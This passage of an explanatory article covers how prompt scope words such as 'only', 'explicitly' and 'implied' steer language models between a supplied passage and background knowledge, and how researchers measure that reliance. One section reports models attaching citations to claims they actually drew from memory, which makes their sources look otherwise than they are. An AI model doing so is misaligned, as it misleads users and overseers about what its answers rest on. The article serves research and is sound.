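# How Instructions Make a Language Model Rely on a Text or on Its Own Background Knowledge

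## What a model draws on when it reads a passage, and what scope words ask of it

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue text that a user gives it. People use these models mostly to answer questions and carry out tasks. The user's text often has two parts, an instruction and a passage. The instruction sets the task, such as answering a question, listing dates or summarising a complaint. The passage is the text the model is given to work from, such as a contract, a medical note or a page fetched by a search engine. Researchers usually call the passage the "context". When software finds the passages automatically and gives them to the model, they call the process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

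A model can also draw on its background knowledge, the many facts it acquired in training and can state without a passage. Papers mostly call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Augenstein (2025) defines it this way in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, and *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) pairs it with "contextual knowledge", the information a model receives only when it is answering.

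Many instructions contain scope words, such as "only", "explicitly", "implied" and "your own knowledge". These determine whether the model may use the passage or its own background knowledge, and how far it may go beyond the passage's wording. They matter because an answer doesn't show which source it came from. Suppose someone gives a model an encyclopedia page about the Rio Olympics and asks what year they took place. The page contains "2016" and the model's memory very likely does too, so the reply looks the same whichever source produced it.

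A model can cite a passage even when its claim came from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested six small and mid-sized open models. They took a number, typically a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and its memory if it repeated the original. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as to claims that came from the passages. The usual safeguard, an automated check of whether the passages support the claim, could not distinguish the two groups.

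The rate depends a lot on the test. On one model of about 7 billion parameters, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved the date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, had earlier called this behavior post-rationalization, meaning that the model answers from its background knowledge and then cites a document that happens to agree. They reported that up to 57% of citations were of this kind. The two studies used different models and tests, so none of these figures is a general rate. Both show that a reader cannot tell from an answer or its footnotes where the answer came from.

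### One passage and five questions

A small invented passage shows what scope words ask for.

> Maria came in shaking her umbrella. She put her insulin in the fridge and read a leaflet that said Sydney is the capital of Australia.

The table gives the right answer to each of five questions under three common instructions. An answer counts as right if it follows the instruction, even if it is false.

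| Question | "Only what is explicitly stated" | "Include what is implied" | "Use your own knowledge as well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the insulin? | In the fridge | In the fridge | In the fridge |
| Was it raining? | Not stated | Probably | Probably |
| Does someone in the home have diabetes? | Not stated | Probably, if a medical fact may count as part of reading | Very probably, and most likely Maria |
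| What is the capital of Australia? | The leaflet gives Sydney | The leaflet gives Sydney | Canberra; the leaflet is wrong |
| How old is Maria? | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |

The insulin is the easy case. The passage has the answer in plain words and no instruction changes it. (A pedant could object that Maria put the insulin in the fridge and somebody may have taken it out again. Even the easy case has a sliver of inference in it.)

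The passage doesn't mention rain. A reader infers it from the umbrella and could be wrong, since snow or a garden sprinkler could also explain the umbrella. The diabetes question is similar but depends more on outside knowledge, because a reader who doesn't know what insulin treats cannot answer it. The passage doesn't mention a home either, and the fridge could be in an office, so the answers in the middle column need hedging. Two careful people could disagree about whether the passage implies diabetes or the reader supplies it, and neither would be wrong.

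The capital of Australia example is a knowledge conflict, a case in which the passage contradicts the model's background knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists this kind of conflict alongside two others, in which passages contradict one another or the model gives different answers from memory when a question is reworded. Scope words most directly address the conflict between passage and memory. This conflict is probably less common in ordinary use than its prominence in the research suggests. Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in passages that real searches return, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effect.

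It helps to judge separately whether a model followed the instruction and whether its answer was true, both on this question and elsewhere. Under "only what is explicitly stated", the answer "Canberra" is true but breaks the instruction, while "Sydney" follows the instruction but is false. "The leaflet gives Sydney" follows the instruction and is true. It is also more exact, since the passage only records what a leaflet claimed. But experiments often rule out answers like this. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), a benchmark built around knowledge conflicts, ends the rules of its main prompt with "Do not explain or add extra words", which leaves no room to attribute the claim. Short answers are easier to score, but they force a choice between the passage and background knowledge that a person writing a full sentence could often avoid.

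The passage does not give Maria's age. Allowing the model to use background knowledge does not help, because it has none about this Maria. It can infer little more than that she is probably not a toddler, since she reads leaflets.

### Four settings in one instruction

The three instructions in the table are better understood as combinations of four separate settings than as points on a single scale from strict to loose. Real prompts specify some of these settings and leave others open.

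Source restriction limits the model to one source. Lai and Huang use the wording "Answer the question using ONLY the provided context". *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), which tests models on facts from a structured database, uses "Base your answer exclusively on the facts provided below". An instruction can also restrict the model to its own knowledge. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), researchers press a false answer on a model and then ask the question again, in one version with the words "Answer now from your own knowledge, disregarding any prior claims."

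Inference permission determines whether, and how far, the model may go beyond explicit content, meaning what the passage states outright or in a plain paraphrase. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* allows "calculations and logical deductions based strictly on the provided text" in one sample prompt and forbids inference in another with the instruction "Do not assume or infer from the provided facts". Often a single adverb sets this permission. The passage-only prompt in *FutureBench* lets the model answer if the passage "directly supports an answer", leaving the model to decide how direct the support must be.

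Source priority determines which source the model should follow when the passage and its background knowledge disagree. It matters only when the instruction allows both. Lai and Huang's baseline prompt allows both and tells the model, in case of conflict, to "provide the answer you believe is correct". Another of their prompts gives the passage precedence. The phrase "use your own knowledge as well" sets no priority, but the table puts Canberra in that column because most people who add the phrase want true answers.

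The remaining setting is what the model should do when the permitted information does not settle the question. Declining to answer is then called abstention. Some prompts prescribe a code word, such as Lai and Huang's "NOT_SUPPORTED". Others prescribe a sentence, such as "I don't have the information needed to answer that", which OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-4.1* suggests. Without such a rule, a model that may use only the passage must still respond when asked Maria's age, but the instruction does not specify whether it should guess, refuse or apologize.

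OpenAI's guide includes a sample prompt for combining a passage with the model's own knowledge. The model is told to use the passage by default, but it may draw on some of its own knowledge if "other basic knowledge is needed to answer" and it is confident. This covers when the model may add to the passage, but not when it may overrule it. The leaflet, for example, offers an answer, Sydney, so on a literal reading no other knowledge is needed and the model should reply "Sydney". A less literal reader would say that answering correctly requires knowledge that corrects the leaflet, and would reply "Canberra".

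A writer can also combine settings in a prompt without noticing. For example, a prompt for checking whether a passage is trustworthy may also make that passage the primary source. *FutureBench* exists largely because of this combination. Lai and Huang treat checking a passage and giving it priority as different decisions, and vary them in separate prompts.

### What "explicit" rules out

The scope words "explicit" and "explicitly" cause the most trouble because they can restrict two things at once. An instruction to "use only explicit information" may bar facts from outside the passage, inferences from the passage, or both.

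If the model is also asked how many things Maria handled, the answer is three (the umbrella, the insulin and the leaflet), but the passage never states the number. If "explicit" bars only outside facts, "three" is a fine answer, since counting requires none. If it bars inference, the right answer is "not stated". A third reading, unusual but not absurd, bars inference but allows outside facts, as when an editor asks for a plain report of a document with its factual errors corrected. On that reading, the model should supply Canberra but not mention the rain.

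Google's guide warns that a broad instruction such as "do not infer" can lead the model to skip basic logic or arithmetic, or to stop combining information from different parts of a document. The guide's example is "What was the profit? Do not infer." If a report lists revenue of 10 million and costs of 8 million but has no line for profit, a model that follows the instruction literally should decline to give the figure, which is almost certainly not what the user wanted. Google advises writers to explicitly permit deduction and forbid outside information. Its explanation fits the ambiguity, but the guide gives no figures for how often the broad wording fails, so this is a developer's experience and not a measurement.

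The same guide also contains a prompt that forbids the model to use its "own knowledge or common sense" or to make inferences, and requires it to report that information is unavailable if the exact answer is not written in the passage. The prompt also tells the model to treat any fact the passage does not mention as "completely untruthful". That is different from abstaining, so if the passage does not mention rain, the prompt supports answering "Was it raining?" with either "not stated", under the abstention rule, or "no", because unmentioned facts count as untrue.

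In its guide, OpenAI says a model sometimes needs its own knowledge "to connect concepts or make logical jumps", and contrasts this with cases where the model should use only the passage. OpenAI thus describes logical steps as drawing on background knowledge, while Google's recommended wording treats them as part of using the passage. Developers who have learned from different guides may therefore mean quite different things by "use only the documents".

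The research literature is not uniform either. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) counts a conclusion as explicit if it follows from the words and grammar of the text, through synonyms, paraphrase or working out whom a pronoun refers to. A conclusion is implied if it takes a further mental step, for example one involving logical reasoning, world knowledge, conversational habits or figurative language. In one example, a cashier asks a shopper called Alex for a bag, and Alex curses himself for forgetting it and says he needs to buy one. It is explicit that Alex needs to buy a bag, and implied that the shop does not give bags away. Because this definition treats purely logical deductions as implied, an instruction to use "only explicit information" would exclude the deductions that Google wants to keep.

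Huang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Explicit and Implicit Knowledge for Multi-hop Question Answering*, use the same two words differently. They call the whole passage "explicit knowledge" and what the model learned in training "implicit knowledge". A request to include implicit knowledge would therefore refer to Canberra in their sense, but to the free bags in Havaldar and colleagues' sense.

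The distinction between explicit and implied conclusions can still be useful. When Havaldar and colleagues had people check the labels of a classifier trained to separate the two, the checkers agreed with 92.0% of the labels. They also agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.768, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). People can apply the distinction once someone has defined it for them, which the word "explicitly" alone in a prompt does not do.

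### Implicature, and why inference needs background knowledge

Forbidding outside facts while allowing free inference from the passage would nearly solve the problem for arithmetic, but not for most of what readers take from a text. Philosophers of language have long discussed the reason.

The philosopher H. P. Grice used the term implicature for meaning that a speaker conveys without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Barb has not said that she will stay away, and her sentence does not mean that, but Alan understands it at once. To do so, he needs her words, his question, the assumption that she was answering it, and some background knowledge, such as the fact that going to Paul's party is not itself work. If he had asked what she was doing today,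 the same words would have conveyed only that she was going to work. People sometimes shorten the definition to "something meant but not said", but the same encyclopedia's *Notes to Implicature* point out that this leaves out that the speaker means one thing by saying another.

A speaker can usually take back a conversational implicature like this one without contradiction. Barb could have gone on, "But I might be able to leave early." The same is true of the rain in Maria's passage. If the passage also said "The neighbour's sprinkler had caught her again", readers would no longer infer rain, but nothing in the original would become false. The count of three things is different, because no later sentence can undo it without contradicting what came before.

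Instructions also tend to blur the difference between implying, which speakers and writers do, and inferring, which hearers and readers do. Whoever wrote that Maria came in shaking her umbrella probably meant readers to picture bad weather. It's unclear whether the writer also meant to tell them about diabetes or only wanted something to put in the fridge, but a reader can infer diabetes either way. Read strictly, "include what can be inferred" therefore covers much more than "include what is implied", which covers only what the writer meant to convey.

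The role of background knowledge is clearest with the steps written out. Let P be what the passage states, K a piece of background knowledge, and C the conclusion. In the rain case:

- P: Maria came in shaking her umbrella.
- K: People shake umbrellas to get water off them, and the water is usually rain.
- C: It was probably raining.

C does not follow from P alone, so a model that really set aside everything it learned in training would have no K and could not reach C, even if it were allowed to infer. The same holds for the diabetes example, where K is a medical fact. It even holds for Google's profit example, since the model has to know that profit is revenue minus costs, which the document may never state. In the capital of Australia example, by contrast, the correct answer comes entirely from K, and P supplies only a wrong one.

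Inferences differ in how much K they need and of what sort. An abstract in Stanford University's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* describes the aim of drawing conclusions from a text as a person would, with whatever common sense that takes. In its example, Romano Prodi meets George Bush to discuss the abolition of farming subsidies in Europe and the US. A reader can infer that there are farming subsidies in the US from little more than the meaning of "abolition". Likewise, "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all of them do, and hearers need hardly more than a command of English to understand this. The inference about umbrellas requires everyday experience, and the one about insulin requires a little schooling.

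Implicitness also comes in degrees. In *ImpScore*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define it as the distance between a sentence's literal meaning and what the speaker intends by it, and they trained a program to score that distance. "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" can be a complaint about someone's loud voice, but "You are talking too loudly" makes the same complaint almost literally. The researchers object to labelling every sentence as either explicit or implicit, and on this evidence the objection seems fair.

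Early tests of language models suggest that much of the difficulty lay in K. In *Large Language Models Are Not Zero-Shot Communicators* (2022), Ruis, Khan and colleagues gave models questions with indirect replies, such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" answered by "I wore gloves", and tested whether the models favoured the right yes or no. Without worked examples, the best model scored 72%, compared with 86% for people. The gap of about 14 percentage points grew to 24 on items that needed common-sense knowledge. Those models are long out of date, and their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. But the pattern is what one would expect if understanding an implied meaning partly depends on bringing the right background knowledge to it.

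Some later prompts make that ingredient part of the instruction. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) gives the model a short summary of Grice's theory before the question, including the point that a hearer uses "context, background knowledge, and reasoning about the speaker's intent". A prompt might instead restrict the model to the passage and also ask for everything the passage implies. Taken literally, that prompt allows the conclusion but forbids one of its premises. People who write such prompts presumably mean that the model may use common sense to understand the passage but may not add facts to it. They would accept the rain but not Canberra. They might well disagree among themselves about the insulin, and the model has only their wording from which to work out what they meant.

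## How reliance on the passage is measured

The simplest way to test what a scope word does is to give a model the same question and passage twice and change only the instruction. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses such pairs. In one, the passage says that the capital of France is London, the question asks for the capital of France, and the instruction is either "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context". Since nothing else differs, a change in the answer from London to Paris must come from the instruction.

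To check whether the model already knew about Paris, which a pair like this doesn't show, researchers ask the same question without the passage. This is called a no-context probe. Lai and Huang probe every model on every question and label a question "known" for a model that answers it correctly and "unknown" for one that answers wrongly or doesn't answer. The date of an event is a poor substitute for the probe, because a model may not know about events from before its training cutoff. Of 1,825 questions about such events, GPT-5.1 could answer 1,422 without the passage and DeepSeek-V3 could answer 749.

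Runs without a passage serve two purposes, and each needs different wording. A prompt meant to test what the model knows should invite it to answer from memory. When the purpose is to measure how much a passage helps, the runs with and without it should use identical instructions, because otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the passage with that of the instruction. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* retracts one of its early results because of this mistake.

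### What each kind of passage reveals

What an answer reveals depends on the passage and on what the model already knew.

| Passage | The model knows the answer | The model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| True | A right answer reveals little, since either source could have supplied it | A right answer very probably came from the passage |
| False | The answer shows which source won | The answer shows whether the model accepts a claim it has nothing to set against |
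| Irrelevant, or lacking the answer | A right answer probably came from memory | Only abstention is sound; anything else is a guess |

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) names two of these cells: "correction", where a true passage can correct a model that was wrong, and "resistance", where a false passage may mislead a model that was right. The same fact can test correction in one model and resistance in another, so the benchmark sorts its facts separately for each model.

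Lai and Huang give each question three passages (one true, one false and one insufficient) and use the same three under every instruction, so that the effect of a more convincing false passage isn't mistaken for an effect of the instruction. The passages are similar in length and written in the same news style. Automated checks confirm that the true passage contains the right answer, that the false one contains the planted answer and not the right one, and that the insufficient one contains neither. Lai and Huang note that these checks can miss errors, because a passage can mention a name without supporting the claim, or imply an answer without naming it.

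Irrelevant passages test whether a model can ignore a text. In *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of techniques for steering how models use passages, models with strong memories did well on them. But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which six models, when given a passage, disregarded the answer from their training in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. Knowing the answer apparently helps, but an irrelevant passage can still lead a model to disregard it.

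A passage that lacks the answer is most useful when paired with one that has it. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) makes such pairs by changing a sufficient passage just enough to remove the key information. The model should answer from the intact version and abstain on the other. If it still gives the right answer without the key information, the answer may have come from memory. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) similarly removes evidence from linguistics olympiad puzzles, which supply everything a solver needs in a few example sentences. Three leading models were explicitly told to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, but they rarely did and often still answered correctly. They may have remembered published puzzles or worked out the answers from the remaining evidence, and removing evidence is not enough on its own to show which.

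### Counting answers

The oldest common measure is the memorization ratio, which comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). Researchers replace the answer in a passage with another, such as a different singer's name, and count how often the model keeps its old one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, give the formula. If O is the share of responses that contain the original answer and S the share that contain the substitute, then

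> memorization ratio = O / (O + S)

A perfectly context-faithful model scores 0. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 gave the original answer 32.1% of the time and the substitute 59.0% of the time, so its ratio was 32.1 / 91.1, or 35.2%. The calculation excludes responses with neither answer. A model that gave the original answer once, gave the substitute once and refused 98 times would therefore score 50%, the same as a model that gave each answer 50 times.

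The ratio, and how it changes with model size, also depends on which questions are included. Zhou and colleagues normally use only questions that the model can answer without a passage, because it has no memorized answer to give to the others. Larger models had lower ratios on those questions. On the full set, they had higher ratios because they had memorized more answers (2,773 for the largest model and 121 for the smallest).

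The choice of substitute answer also affects the result. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* found that the model it tested kept its original answer far more often when that answer was a number or a date. When the researchers replaced a number with a piece of text, the model gave the original at least 83% of the time. Somebody's name is an implausible answer to "how many", so a high ratio may be due more to a poor substitution than to the model's tendency to keep its original answer.

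The memorization ratio covers only one instruction at a time. Minder and colleagues use pair accuracy instead, which gives credit for an item only if the model obeys both instructions:

> pair accuracy = (1/N) × Σ Fᵢ × Iᵢ

Here N is the number of items. Fᵢ is 1 if the model gives the passage's answer when told to follow the passage, and 0 otherwise. Iᵢ is 1 if it gives the answer from background knowledge when told to ignore the passage, and 0 otherwise. Pair accuracy can't be calculated from the two separate success rates alone. If a model succeeds on 80 of 100 items when told to follow the passage and on 70 when told to ignore it, its pair accuracy can be anything from 50% to 70%, depending on how many items it fails under both instructions.

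Four hypothetical models show why one-sided scores mislead. Each can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly from memory, and each question has a true passage and a false one. The last model follows the instruction. When the instruction allows both sources, it answers from memory if it can and otherwise from the passage.

| Measure | Always copies | Always uses memory | Always refuses | Does as told |
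|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the false passage's answer when told to follow it | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gives the true answer when told to ignore the false passage | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Pair accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Memorization ratio when told to follow (known items) | 0% | 100% | Undefined | 0% |
| False-answer adoption, both sources allowed | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Accuracy on true passages, both sources allowed | 100% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

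The copier gets perfect scores for following the passage and on the memorization ratio, even though it ignores instructions. Pair accuracy reveals this failure, but it also lowers a model's score for answers the model doesn't know. The obedient model scores 60% only because it doesn't know the other 40 answers, and it would score 100% on the items it knows. A no-context probe, which asks the questions without the passage, is needed to distinguish missing knowledge from failure to follow instructions.

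The last two rows need to be read together for the same reason. False-answer adoption is the share of responses to false passages that repeat the planted answer, so a model that refuses every question scores zero. Lai and Huang sort each response into one of four groups (planted answer, right answer, abstention, other error) and report adoption alongside accuracy on true passages, so that a prompt doesn't look safe just because it stops the model from answering.

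Researchers also compare two prompts item by item. Suppose the model adopts the planted answer on b items only under the new prompt and on c items only under the old one. With N items in total, adoption changes by 100 × (b − c) / N percentage points. If N is 200, b is 30 and c is 10, adoption rises by 10 points. It would rise by the same amount if b were 20 and c were 0, but the effect would be much more uniform, so both counts are useful alongside the difference.

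*HealthContradict* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting medical texts, scores how a model's answers change after it reads a passage. The first score is the share of initially wrong answers that stay wrong after the model reads a true passage. The second is the share of initially right answers that turn wrong after it reads a false one. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong unaided and 10 of those stay wrong after it reads a true passage, the first score is 25%. If 12 of the 60 right answers turn wrong after it reads a false passage, the second is 20%. *HealthContradict* calls the first failure "over-reliance on parametric knowledge", which goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a model can also stay wrong by misreading the passage.

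### Shifts that don't change the answer

A passage can make a model much less sure of its answer without changing it, and none of the counts above would register this. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, also object that the memorization ratio boils a model's behavior down to one number and covers only passages that contradict it. They use the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers instead. For a question q, a passage c and possible answers a, the persuasion score is

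> ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

where p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a after the passage, and p(a | q) is its probability averaged over all the passages under consideration. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The susceptibility score belongs to the question, and is the average persuasion score across passages, weighted by how likely each passage is:

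> χ(q) = Σ p(c) × ψ(c, q), summed over the passages c

That average is the mutual information between passage and answer, or how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A susceptibility of 0 means that the passage makes no difference to the answer. The maximum is the uncertainty of the averaged answers, reached when the passage completely determines the answer.

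Suppose a model reads either the leaflet that names Sydney as Australia's capital or an atlas page that names Canberra, with equal probability. It gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40% after the leaflet, and 90% and 10% after the atlas page. The averages are 75% and 25%, so the leaflet's persuasion score is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25), or about 0.054 nats. The atlas page scores about 0.072. The susceptibility is the average of the two scores, about 0.063 nats out of a possible 0.562. Canberra is the more likely answer after either text, so a count of final answers would show no effect.

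Both passages get a positive score here, although they push the model in opposite directions. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a targeted persuasion score, which depends on a target answer chosen by the researcher. In its basic form, the score is the target's probability with the passage minus its probability without one. If the model with no passage also gives Sydney 25%, then with Sydney as the target the leaflet scores +0.15 and the atlas page −0.15. Another version accounts for how close answers are to one another, so moving a film rating from 1 to 4 counts as progress when the target is 5.

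Researchers have to approximate these scores. Du and colleagues sampled 600 passages per topic and, to save computation, looked only at the probabilities of the next token (a word or piece of a word), not of whole answers. Liu, Du and colleagues, in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, call exact computation difficult and the sampling method inefficient. The scores also match the model's behavior only loosely. Passages whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher persuasion scores than those whose answer it didn't in 59% of topics for open questions, but in only 34% for yes-or-no questions. The scores are better suited to detecting small influences than to predicting the model's answer.

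### What the model knew beforehand

A single no-context probe treats knowledge as a switch that is on or off. But a model may give the right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, or change its answer when someone rewords the question. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, replace the single answer with 100, spread over 20 paraphrases of the question. They then run up to four statistical tests:

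1. Are most of the responses invalid, for example refusals? If so, the model lacks the knowledge.
2. Do the valid answers look like random guessing among the options? If so, it also lacks the knowledge.
3. Which options can be dropped because the model clearly favors others?
4. Does it clearly prefer one of the two that remain?

The model's knowledge is classified as consistent and correct, consistent and wrong, conflicting but with the right answer among those the model favors, conflicting and without the right answer among them, or absent.

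Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital 100 times. It answers Canberra 52 times, Sydney 40 times and Melbourne 4 times, and refuses 4 times. Refusals are rare, the answers aren't random, and Melbourne is ruled out as a favorite. But 52 and 40 are too close to show a preference in the last test, so the status is conflicting, with the right answer among the favorites. A single probe would more likely than not have recorded this item as known. If the model then answered "Sydney" after reading the leaflet, a researcher might conclude that the leaflet had overridden its knowledge, even though the model gives that answer 40% of the time without the leaflet.

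Xiao and colleagues also show why a general measure of uncertainty is no substitute for measuring whether one answer leads the others. A split of 45%, 45% and 10% among three answers has almost the same entropy (about 1.37 bits) as a split of 60%, 20% and 20%, but only the second has a single top answer.

The nine models tested had consistent knowledge more often than conflicting knowledge, so a single probe is probably right much of the time. Supporting passages raised the share of consistent, correct knowledge for every model and on all four question sets. But they also sometimes led a model to guess, as with the Gemma models on questions from Google searches, possibly because the passages were long.

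The method takes 100 responses for every one that Lai and Huang take, and they acknowledge that they chose their approach to save resources. The statuses also depend on the number of samples. When 100 valid answers are divided between two options, the last test detects a preference only if the split is at least about 60 to 40. With more samples, some "conflicting" items would become "consistent".

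### Longer answers

All these measures assume a short answer that a program can match. A summary or an explanation may contain twenty statements, some from the passage and some not. For such text Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, developed CoPE, short for Context and Parametric Evaluation. A language model splits both the passage and the response into minimal factual claims. A second program, trained to judge whether one text entails another, scores each claim in the response against the passage from 0 to 1, and a claim that scores above 0.7 counts as contextual. Everything else counts as parametric. The contextual knowledge score is then

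> CK = 100 × (claims the passage entails) / (all claims in the response)

If a response to the passage about Maria says that she came in, had an umbrella and put insulin in the fridge, and that it was raining, the passage entails every claim except the one about rain, so CK is 75. The claim about rain counts as parametric, although a good reader would have inferred it from the umbrella. CoPE therefore doesn't separate inferences from added facts, and Tao and colleagues say that their parametric category may include new inferences.

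A second score, context recall, measures how much of the passage the response uses. Recall for any part of the passage is the number of claims in the response that the part entails, divided by the number of sentences in the part. If the last quarter of the passage has 12 sentences and entails 3 of the response's claims, its recall is 25%.

Tao and colleagues gave six models up to 50 sentences from Wikipedia articles in English, Spanish or Danish and asked them to write about the topic. In English, most models' CK scores leveled off at around 70 to 75. Models drew most on the first quarter of the passage and least on the last, a pattern the researchers call "lost-in-the-later". Fifty short sentences are far less text than these models can read. Shuffling the sentences changed recall by only about 5%, so the pattern has more to do with a sentence's position than with Wikipedia putting the important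 facts first.

The study's two reasoning models, o3 and Qwen 3 235B, work through intermediate steps before answering, and they reached a CK of only about 55. Tao and colleagues suggest that longer, step-by-step answers drift away from the passage. Alternatively, these models may make more inferences, many of which CoPE counts as parametric. The published scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

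The results of prompting an ordinary model to think step by step are more mixed than the paper's summary, which states that such prompts reduce use of the passage. With Llama 3.2 90B in English, CK rose from 70.45 to 73.10, while recall fell. The answers were often less than half as long, partly because the reasoning used up the output limit. A short answer can omit most of the passage even when nearly all of its content comes from it.

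Scope words had a moderate effect on the same model. Telling it to use only the passage and add nothing raised CK to 75.86, and also asking it to draw evenly on all parts of the passage raised CK to 78.72. Under both instructions, CoPE still classified more than a fifth of the claims as unsupported by the passage.

The test of CoPE's accuracy was fairly easy. The researchers assembled responses in which two-thirds of the sentences came from the passage and the rest from unrelated topics, and CoPE recovered the proportion almost exactly (66.94 against 66.66 in English). Real background knowledge is harder to tell apart from the passage because it is about the same topic. A claim that the passage entails may still have come from the model's memory, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge showed by swapping numbers, and this must happen often when the subjects come from Wikipedia. CK measures how much of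 a response the passage supports, which is an upper estimate of how much the model took from the passage.

Tao and colleagues also report that responses with higher CK contained fewer hallucinations, meaning unsupported claims. They checked for hallucinations by comparing the responses with Wikipedia, which is where the passages came from, so some of that association was built into the method. Researchers have to score truth separately to find out whether grounded claims are true. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) does this for questions about places, labeling each claim by source (the supplied brief or elsewhere) and by correctness. These labels separate reading errors, such as miscounting restaurants that the brief lists correctly, from hallucinations, such as inventing a fact about the neighborhood. A single score for the whole answer would not distinguish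 the two.

### Which answer counts as right

When a passage is false, researchers must choose whether to score a model's answer against the passage or against the facts. Zhou and colleagues score against the passage, so a model that always repeats the substituted name gets a perfect score. Lai and Huang score against the facts under every instruction, even one that gives the passage priority. If a prompt says to use only the leaflet and the model gives the leaflet's false answer, "Sydney", Zhou and colleagues would count a success, while Lai and Huang would count a false-answer adoption. The first method measures whether the model obeyed the instruction, and the second measures whether its answer was true. If the model obeys "use only the passage" when the passage is wrong, false-answer adoption should therefore rise.

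Scoring can obscure this distinction even after researchers have drawn it. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, a change in how the scoring program read free-form answers reversed which of two instructions scored higher. When the scorer is itself a language model, its background knowledge can affect the scores. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from true and from counterfactual data, and measured how faithful each text was to its data. The penalty for counterfactual data was 0.049 with one judge model and 0.177 with another, on the same texts. Compared with human labels, the judges were somewhat more lenient when the data were true, and this difference in leniency was several times the 0.049 penalty. Lai and Huang's scores also depend on a model's judgment. A second model agreed with 92.0% of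 a sample of 200 labels, but no person checked them.

Researchers can keep both answers instead of choosing one. *When Context Misleads* (2026) records a "world answer" and a "context answer" for each conflict, and removes items where the two mean the same thing. Suppose a model is told to use only the passage, and on 100 false passages it gives the context answer 80 times and the world answer 15 times, and abstains 5 times. It followed the instruction in 80% of cases and gave the true answer in 15%. If the instruction had been to ignore the passage, the same responses would have followed it in 15% of cases, and the share of true answers would still be 15%.

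## "Explicit" and "implicit" in instructions for extracting and labelling information

People often use language models to turn text into data. In extraction, the model finds particular items in a text, such as the main diagnosis in a hospital note, and records them in a fixed format. In labelling, it assigns a text or sentence to a category. Instructions for both often contain "explicit", "implied" or a similar word, and their writers usually expect a stricter word to produce fewer but more reliable items.

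A proper test of that expectation changes only the scope words. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) ran a small one in *ConflictScore*. Their software uses a language model to compare a claim with one document at a time and label each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. If at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it, the software reports a conflict. The standard prompt counts a document as support even if it backs only part of the claim, so an article about coffee and alertness would support the claim that coffee improves alertness but can disturb sleep. For the strict version, the researchers deleted every mention of partial support from the prompt. They tried both versions on 100 randomly chosen examples.

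In the results, precision is the share of reported conflicts that were real, and recall is the share of real conflicts that the software reported.

| Measure | Partial support counts | Prompt doesn't mention partial support |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Recall | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| Accuracy | 0.920 | 0.930 |

These rates correspond to 67 examples with a real conflict and 33 without one. Both versions found 60 of the 67 conflicts, and the standard version also raised one false alarm. The results therefore differ by one example in a hundred. The difference is in the expected direction but far too small to support a conclusion.

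The test was also unlikely to show more. Deleting the permission to accept partial support is weaker than forbidding it, and a model may go on accepting it if nobody tells it not to. Many of the claims have only one part ("Infinite scrolling is a good web design technique"), so there is little to support partially. The software's verdict can also stay the same when the labels it is based on change. If three documents support a claim and one contradicts it, two of the three could switch to "irrelevant" and the software would still report a conflict. Partial support is also not quite the same as implied support, since a document can state half a claim explicitly.

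Liu and colleagues also tested a direct ban on inference, alongside other instructions. They asked three models to write short reports from conflicting documents. One prompt told the model to hedge, name its sources, acknowledge disagreements and not "infer beyond what is stated in the documents". Compared with a plain prompt, the share of claims that the documents disputed changed by less than two percentage points, falling slightly for two models and rising for the third.

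### What a stricter word should trade

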